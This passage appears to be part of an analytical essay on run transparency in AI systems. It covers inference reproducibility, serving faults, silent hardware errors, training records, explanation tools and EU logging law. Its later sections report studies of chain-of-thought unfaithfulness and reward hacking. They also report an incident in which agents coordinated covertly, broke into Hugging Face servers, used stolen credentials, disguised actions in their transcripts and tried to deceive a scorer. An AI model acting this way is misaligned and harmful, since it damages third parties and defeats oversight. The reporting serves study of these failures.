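I think fixing the order of additions is a better remedy than keeping a fuller record, because the other requests in the batch then don't affect the answer and the record can omit them. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to repeat an answer exactly would have to know how many other users' requests shared the server at each step and, for a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps also what those requests contained, which is private.

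Even with the fix, a different GPU or a new library version may round differently, and large providers use several kinds of chip. Karvonen and colleagues therefore expect that people will often have to settle for checking a run statistically. In their method, the provider and the checker share a seed. The checker runs the provider's returned text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position.

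More than 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, the copy could typically have chosen from only two or three tokens. The checker starts from the provider's text at every position, which matters because small differences add up. If the copy wrote its own answer with a 98 per cent chance of matching each token, it would get through 100 tokens without a difference only about 13 per cent of the time. A run can therefore be checked almost token by token even when nobody can reproduce the whole text.

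### Three faults in serving a model

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain about the quality of its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic.
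- On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so that a person who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the answer.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden fault in a compiler. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

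Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and "Nice" 0.1. If the compiler fault makes the code lose the most probable token and draw from the rest, the answer is "Lyon" two times out of three. The network calculated the probabilities correctly, and someone who completely understood its learned algorithm would have expected "Paris".

Anthropic fixed the TPU and compiler faults by undoing changes to its serving software, so the weights didn't cause them. It fixed the problem involving the servers for long inputs by sending requests to the right servers, though it doesn't say whether the long-input servers used exactly the same weights as the others.

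Creel anticipates this kind of case. She lists artifacts that arise when software translates a program into machine code among those that run transparency helps people detect. A compiler fault is a permanent feature of the compiled code, and so a matter of structural transparency, but the effects of this one appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and changed with the operations that ran before or after it. Finding out which answers it had spoiled would have required records of individual runs.

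Anthropic had trouble getting such records. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change how the fault behaved. The company's privacy controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those that users hadn't reported. Its regular quality tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

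A better log would have made some of this easier. Recording which kind of server handled each request takes very little space, and comparing those records with users' complaints might have exposed the misrouting within days. The privacy controls are easier to justify, since most users would presumably want the company to keep them. Because of those controls, engineers with every relevant skill lacked run transparency: the company had deliberately kept them from seeing the inputs.

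### Errors that leave no trace

Chips in data centres sometimes return wrong results without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Memory usually has codes that detect and repair flipped bits. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a passing error in arithmetic is harder to catch because it affects one calculation and leaves no trace in the hardware. A log of the inputs, the software and the model of chip would be the same whether or not the error had happened.

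Such errors are rare on any one chip but likely in a large training run. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detection system that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production use, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Training Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights, used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). That is about 21 million GPU-hours, so we would expect about 11 incidents at the same rate.

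Meta attributed six interruptions of that run to silent corruption, or 1.4 per cent of the unexpected interruptions according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Google estimated one incident of silent corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures come from different hardware and detection methods, and they exclude errors that nobody noticed.

To find out how much harm these errors do, Ma, Pei and colleagues (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had removed from service. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines produced identical numbers, so the researchers could attribute every difference to a hardware error.

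Some of the faulty machines made no mistakes in some tests, and others made them in sudden bursts. At any single training step, the errors changed the adjustments to the weights by about 5 per cent at most. But over many steps, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, while the loss (the measure of error during training) stayed similar. When the researchers fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a narrower task), the loss rose sharply on a few of the machines, and in some cases this ruined the weights.

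Xia and colleagues deliberately introduced errors during training to find where they do the most damage. Among errors in the forward pass, those in the calculation of how much attention takes from each token had the largest effect on the loss at the end of training, though they barely changed it at first. The models had only about 130 million weights, and the researchers corrupted 100,000 values at a time in one training step out of a hundred, far more than a real fault would be likely to corrupt. The ranking of the locations is therefore more informative than the size of the damage.

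Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that silent corruption can look like harmless numerical noise. This gives engineers a further reason to fix the order of additions. If healthy machines always produce identical results, any difference is a sign of a fault, even a small one that could otherwise pass for noise. Xia and colleagues use this to detect corruption by doing the attention calculations twice and comparing the results. Together with some less demanding checks, this slows training by 2 to 7 per cent.

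### Training as a run

Training is also a run, and a very long one. To repeat it exactly, people would need the learning algorithm's code and settings, the starting weights or the seed that produced them, all the training data in the order the network received it, and the same software and hardware details as for a single response.

The order of the training examples can affect the final weights even in a simple case. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. With the examples 4 and then 8, it moves to 2 and then to 5. In the opposite order, it moves to 4 and stays there. Søgaard's training-opacity, in which experts can't say how the weights resulted from the data, is partly the lack of a record that includes this order.

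The record would also have to include any failures during the run. Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs, or more than 460 in 54 days. After a failure, engineers typically replace the broken machine and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the learning algorithm's state. If a restart changed the order of the data or how the machines shared the work, anyone repeating the run needs to know where it happened.

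Checkpoints also let someone repeat one stretch of training without the rest. Saving one after every step would be the ideal record, but a copy of 405 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 810 gigabytes, so a million steps would fill 810 million gigabytes. Developers therefore keep a small selection, and the steps in between can be recovered only if someone can recompute them.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training reinforces the successful ones, needs an even fuller record because the model produces part of its own training data. The program that runs the model to write answers is often different from the one that adjusts its weights, and rounding can make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, a model's performance collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference.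 Training went smoothly with a standard correction, and also when the two programs gave exactly the same numbers.

Outsiders can study the training of only a few language models in detail. Most "open" models come with their weights but not their training data. Fully open models also come with the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. Examples are the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and the older Pythia family, which EleutherAI released in 2023 with 154 checkpoints per model and the means to reconstruct the exact order of the training data. These releases reveal most of what went into a model, but repeating the training might not produce the same weights, and few people could pay to do it.

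Anyone who has the training data can also search it. The Allen Institute's tool OLMoTrace, released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's models and finds long passages in it that occur word for word in the training text. For the answer about Feynman, it could show documents that contain the same sentence about his birth. This helps readers check whether the model is repeating a source and whether that source is any good.

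But a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The sentence might occur in a thousand documents, and the model might have written it without having seen any particular one of them. The search also misses documents that state the same fact in other words, which may have influenced the weights just as much. To find out whether one document made a difference, someone would have to retrain the model without it and keep everything else the same. If rounding causes two runs on identical data to end with different weights, even that comparison would be hard to interpret, and it would take several runs with the document and several without it.

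### Why records are missing

Better record-keeping would remove some of this opacity but not all of it.

| Why people lack the record | Examples | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody kept it, though it is small | The seed, the software version, the server that handled a request | Keeping it in future |
| It is too large to keep | Every value in a forward pass, the weights after every training step | Repeating the run from a smaller record |
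| No ordinary log would contain it | A silent error in the arithmetic | Doing the calculation twice at the time |
| Somebody has it but doesn't share it | Hidden instructions, training data, users' conversations | Disclosure, or some way to check the run without it |

Of these, a silent error comes closest to being permanently opaque. If engineers saved the original result and the run is otherwise repeatable, they can repeat it on a healthy chip and learn from a different result that something went wrong. Even then, they may never learn which calculation failed.

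Creel excludes secrecy from her definition of opacity, so withheld records don't count as opacity in her sense. They are still the main reason most users of language models know so little about a run. The customer of a commercial model sends a request and receives only text. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes model names in such services as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations".

### Can users check which model ran?

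A provider could save money by serving a smaller model than it advertises, rounding the weights more coarsely, dropping the earlier part of a conversation, or reusing an answer to a similar question. Song lists these and several others, and says customers can't detect them from the text if they happen only occasionally.

Some evidence suggests that sellers substitute models, at least in the unofficial market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 models sold by three of the services by comparing their answers with each model's known patterns, and 11 failed. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through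 the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues call this evidence of substitution rather than proof, and they don't extend it to the other 14 services. Readers of the 187 papers still can't be sure which model produced the results, which is a lack of run transparency. Careful authors could have noticed this and used the official service, or at least disclosed that they hadn't.

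How customers can check a service depends on whether they have a copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, finds only one that customers can carry out alone. They collect answers from the service and from a copy of the model they run themselves, and test whether both sets could come from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a distorted model 77 per cent of the time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes a cheaper variant that compares only one-token answers to an everyday question. If a company keeps its weights secret, customers have no copy to compare with and can only test whether the service has changed since they last collected answers.

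A cooperative provider can offer much more. The check by Karvonen and colleagues detects almost perfectly, from 300 tokens, whether the weights were rounded to 4 bits, but the checker needs the weights and the seed. If the weights are secret, the provider can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. One such system takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

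Song proposes to reduce the computation needed by checking random samples. The provider publishes a kind of sealed fingerprint of its weights, hidden instructions and settings, and after each answer it proves that a random selection of the calculations agrees with them. If half of the calculations were wrong, 20 random checks would miss all the errors about once in a million times. If only 1 per cent were wrong, the checks would miss all the errors 82 per cent of the time. For this reason, Song's default settings, which use far more than 20 checks, still allow a provider to skip just under half the work without being caught. The largest complete tests so far are on small models, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about seven and a half minutes on a GPU.

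If this worked for large models, customers would be well protected against fraud but would still know little about the run. The proof shows that the provider has a computation that fits the sealed settings and leads to the answer. It doesn't show which machine did the work, and by design it reveals neither the weights nor the hidden instructions.

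## What does explaining a single output make known?

A hospital could keep everything needed to repeat the run in which its network diagnosed a patient with flu and still be unable to tell her doctor why the network chose flu, because repeating the run would only produce thousands of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have built tools meant to explain single outputs. Creel analyses two of them and argues that LIME provides functional transparency and DeepDream provides run transparency, but both classifications are doubtful.

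### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a network's decision by fitting a much simpler model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes roughly this procedure:

1. Take the input, such as a rejected loan application, and make many altered copies of it with a different income or different debts. For a photograph, cover parts of the picture with grey.
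2. Run the network on every copy and note its outputs.
3. Fit a linear model to these outputs, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.
4. Report the features with the largest weights.

For the patient with flu, the report might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue.

LIME can give opposite explanations of the exclusive-or network, whose output is h1 − 2 × h2, at different inputs. If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.3, the output is 0.5, and raising either input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. With small enough changes to the inputs, LIME would give both of them positive weights. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.9, the output is 0.3, and raising either input by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, so LIME would give both negative weights. Each explanation is correct for nearby inputs, but someone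 who had only one of them would badly mispredict how the network responds to other inputs.

Creel counts LIME's explanations as functional transparency because they give a doctor the high-level factors behind a decision. She grants that the original network never builds a linear model or a list of symptoms. But functional transparency is supposed to cover the whole system, and LIME covers only the neighbourhood of one input, much like the single paths she rejected in Lipton's test.

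A more basic difficulty is that LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Apart from chance differences between the altered copies of the input, it would give the same explanation for any two programs that compute the same function. One weather program might add up its readings and divide, while another updates a running average after each one, and LIME could not show which was which. People therefore learn about a small part of the input-output function from LIME, in terms they can use.

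A doctor may still find a short list like this more useful than the algorithm. Creel points out that a step-by-step account of the network would mean nothing to most doctors, but a short list can show that the network relies on a strange correlation, such as one between toe injuries and short-sightedness. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that seemed good at distinguishing wolves from huskies, and found that it was relying on snow in the background.

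### Can a false model explain a network?

Some critics think that LIME doesn't explain anything. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such tools produce rationalisations and leave people with "ersatz understanding" of a network that works in a completely different way. As Fleisher reconstructs their argument, LIME's simple model computes a different function from the network's and sometimes gives different outputs, so it probably doesn't help anyone understand the network to a significant degree.

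He accepts both premises. If a simple model matched a network perfectly, people could use it instead of the network. But he denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules didn't interact. A model of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually.

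Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. They can make a model simple enough to grasp, or signal that something makes little difference, as the gas law does by setting the interactions between molecules to zero. They can also remove real causes that would hide the pattern a scientist wants to study, as the infinite population of bats does. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods have the same benefits. For example, when LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face, it treats the background's influence as zero, although the network used those pixels a little.

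The comparison with the gas law is less favourable to LIME than Fleisher suggests. As he notes, scientists know well in which conditions the gas law fails, but someone who receives a LIME report usually doesn't know over what range of inputs it holds. Suppose the exclusive-or network scores loan applications and gives an applicant with inputs of 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.9. According to the LIME report, a higher first input would raise her score. An increase of 0.1 does raise it, but an increase of 0.4 lowers it to 0.7.

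Fleisher admits that current tools have other faults. LIME and another tool, SHAP, can pick out different features as the most important for the same decision, and an adversary can fool some of these tools. He regards these faults as a reason to improve the tools, since he claims only that nothing rules out such explanations in principle. One might ask how anyone could know that an explanation of a network is true if nobody understands the network itself. Fleisher replies that scientists also have access to bat evolution only through models, which they judge by their predictions and explanatory power.

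Networks have an advantage over bats here, because we can test an explanation by changing the input and running the network again. Anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves can paste a husky onto a snowy field and check the new output. If it changes to "wolf", the prediction based on that explanation was correct.

Fleisher's defence succeeds as an account of understanding why a decision came out as it did. In his view, a person understands a decision if they grasp the relevant causal patterns and can use them, and the snow is such a pattern. LIME is therefore useful, but it doesn't provide functional transparency, because the person still doesn't know the algorithm.

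### Pictures of what a network responds to

Google researchers developed DeepDream to find out what features their image classifiers respond to. As Creel describes the method, they start from random noise and repeatedly use the network to judge which of two random changes brings the picture closer to, say, a dumbbell. A faster way is to adjust the picture with the method normally used to train the network. The weights stay fixed, and each pixel changes in whichever direction raises the score for "dumbbell".

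We can do the same with the exclusive-or network. Starting from inputs of 0.2 and 0.3, we raise both equally until the output stops rising, which happens at 0.45 and 0.55, where the output is 1. Someone who saw only this result wouldn't learn that inputs of 1 and 0 also give an output of 1, or that raising both inputs further makes the output fall.

The dumbbell pictures also showed arms lifting the dumbbells. The researchers guessed that the network's training data might not have included any dumbbells without an arm. Creel calls this run transparency because the researchers learned something about the training data from it.

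The dumbbell picture is an odd case of run transparency, because it doesn't record any run that people wanted to understand. The researchers produced it with many new runs, on inputs that no user had supplied. Creel must have the training run in mind, but the picture is only indirect evidence about that run. A network might associate arms with dumbbells even if a tenth of its training pictures had no arms, so someone would have to look at those pictures to find out how many did. The researchers learned directly that arms raise the network's score for "dumbbell", which is a fact about its input-output function.

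Creel also writes that such pictures support a high-level understanding of which features the algorithm uses. By that description, DeepDream should count as a tool for functional transparency as much as LIME does. The two tools are more alike than her classification suggests, since people use LIME to find out how the output changes near an input they already have and DeepDream to find an input that produces a high output.

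Her discussion of what happened next is more convincing. The researchers treated the arms as an artifact, but Creel says this was partly a decision about what a dumbbell should be. Arms are good evidence of dumbbells if the aim is to find dumbbells in photographs of gyms. Nobody could tell from the arms which neurons to change, either, so the usual remedy is to retrain the network with pictures of dumbbells lying on the floor. Creel reports that Roxlo and Reece used pictures like the ones that showed the arms to describe what otherwise opaque classifiers of particle collisions respond to.

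### Tracing one answer through a language model

Neither tool shows the steps between input and output. Researchers at Anthropic developed a method that traces some of these steps in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced it on an 18-layer model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

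A neuron in a language model often has several unrelated functions, so the researchers first trained a replacement for part of the model. It uses 30 million features in place of neurons, and many of these features respond to a single recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. For each prompt, the researchers then worked out which features were active and how strongly each affected the others. They drew this as an attribution graph, a diagram of steps from the prompt to the answer. A full graph is very complicated, so they removed the least important parts and grouped related features by hand.

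The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to test it by changing the features' values in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a step for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. They replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". LIME could have shown at most that "Dallas" and "capital" were important words.

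They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It did two things in parallel:

- On one path, it estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the other, it worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. The second path works like a memorised table of sums. People also use such tables, but few would combine one with a rough estimate.

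The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. Anyone who asked the model how it had added these numbers would therefore have got a false answer.

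The graph explains one run, unlike a circuit that holds for many inputs, but parts of the graph can recur in other runs. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to the year before the journal began, which ends in 9, gives a year ending in 5, and the model wrote 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Such evidence brings people closer to functional transparency because it concerns a procedure the model uses in many places.

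In a medical example, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant who had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested vision problems. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt hadn't named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which is common in bile duct disorders, the other diagnosis in the graph. In another case, the model sensibly suggested asking a man with possible heart failure about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it had compared the two likely diagnoses.

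These cases are the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. In some experiments, the researchers also had to change features far beyond their normal values to affect the output, which suggests that the graph had captured only part of the mechanism.

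The method also doesn't explain attention, which it copies from the original model for each prompt. In the small circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark, for example, an attention head finds the opening mark. A graph that didn't explain how the head does this would leave out one of the most important steps.

An attribution graph is best described as partial run transparency. A complete record of a forward pass contains every value, and the graph gives some of those values a meaning.

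### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is a partial record of the run, produced by the system itself. The model uses it as input while writing the answer, so it can affect the result, unlike the false account of 36 + 59, which the model gave after answering. But a chain of thought may leave out other things that affect the result.

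Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how often models leave out something that changed their answer. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model answered C without the hint and A with it, the hint had very probably caused the change, and they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

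In another experiment, models earned a reward during training for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. They learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six sets of tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

These rates don't mean that most of a chain of thought is false. Following a hint takes no working out, so the model can do it without writing anything. But a single forward pass has a fixed number of steps, so in a long calculation a model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. A reader can therefore expect to learn more from a chain of thought about a difficult proof than about a bias that acts in one step, which is often what people are looking for when they check decisions for unfairness.

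The record can also become less useful as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability (how well people can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought) had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them apart. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Some of these agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know this was happening.

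For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, which about 1,200 agents had used, and around 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with their chains of thought.

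Because people could read these records, the researchers could explain the attack and not just list its steps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published before the investigation, described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting an answer the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. A log of network traffic would have recorded the break-in but not this mistaken belief.

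This explanation relies partly on chains of thought, which can leave out real causes, but it has other support. Agents set traps that would send information about the scorer back to the board after they had submitted their work, which would be pointless if their only goal was to get answers. Other agents also read the messages and acted on them, so the messages influenced events as well as reporting them. By following messages from sender to reader, the researchers could trace how one agent's request for help on 8 July grew into projects involving hundreds of agents.

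At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, were false records because the agent had disguised an action. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the result is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command ran instead. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better disguises, which would be harder to find.

The greater obstacle was the size of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need more than 70 years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented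 differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to protect other agents, but doubted that it would have noticed such lies.

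Reading each transcript separately might not be enough, even for a reader who missed nothing. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter worries that agents could cooperate in ways that no single transcript would reveal, with each agent doing something that looks harmless by itself.

Other questions remained open because the researchers couldn't rerun the model. METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also doesn't know why agents that worked so hard to disguise their actions didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning, although it suspects that training had something to do with it. Running the model again under slightly different conditions would be one way to find out, but about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal prototype that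 OpenAI never intended to release and had locked away after the incident. The researchers had excellent records of what the agents did and wrote, but they couldn't test what would have made them act differently.

### Logs and explanations in European law

The European Union's AI Act deals with records and explanations in separate articles. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The purposes of these records include spotting risks and monitoring systems in use. The article lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those contents include the inputs that led to a match. For other systems, a log might satisfy the article without containing enough to repeat a run.

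Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This doesn't require functional transparency. An employer who rejects an applicant might say that the system ranks candidates, that it ranked her low for lack of experience, and that a manager accepted the ranking.

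Article 12 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86, in a different chapter, was also due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so its practical value is uncertain while the duties to document and log those systems are postponed.

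Fleisher argues that people who suffer from a decision deserve the real reasons for it, in a form they can understand. If the system ranked the applicant low because of her postcode, the employer's explanation is false, even if it is clear. Someone could check it by changing her years of experience and running the system again, but they would need her original application and the same version of the system. The Act requires organisations to keep their logs for at least six months. If the employer keeps them only that long, an applicant who asks for an explanation in the eighth month may get one that nobody can check.
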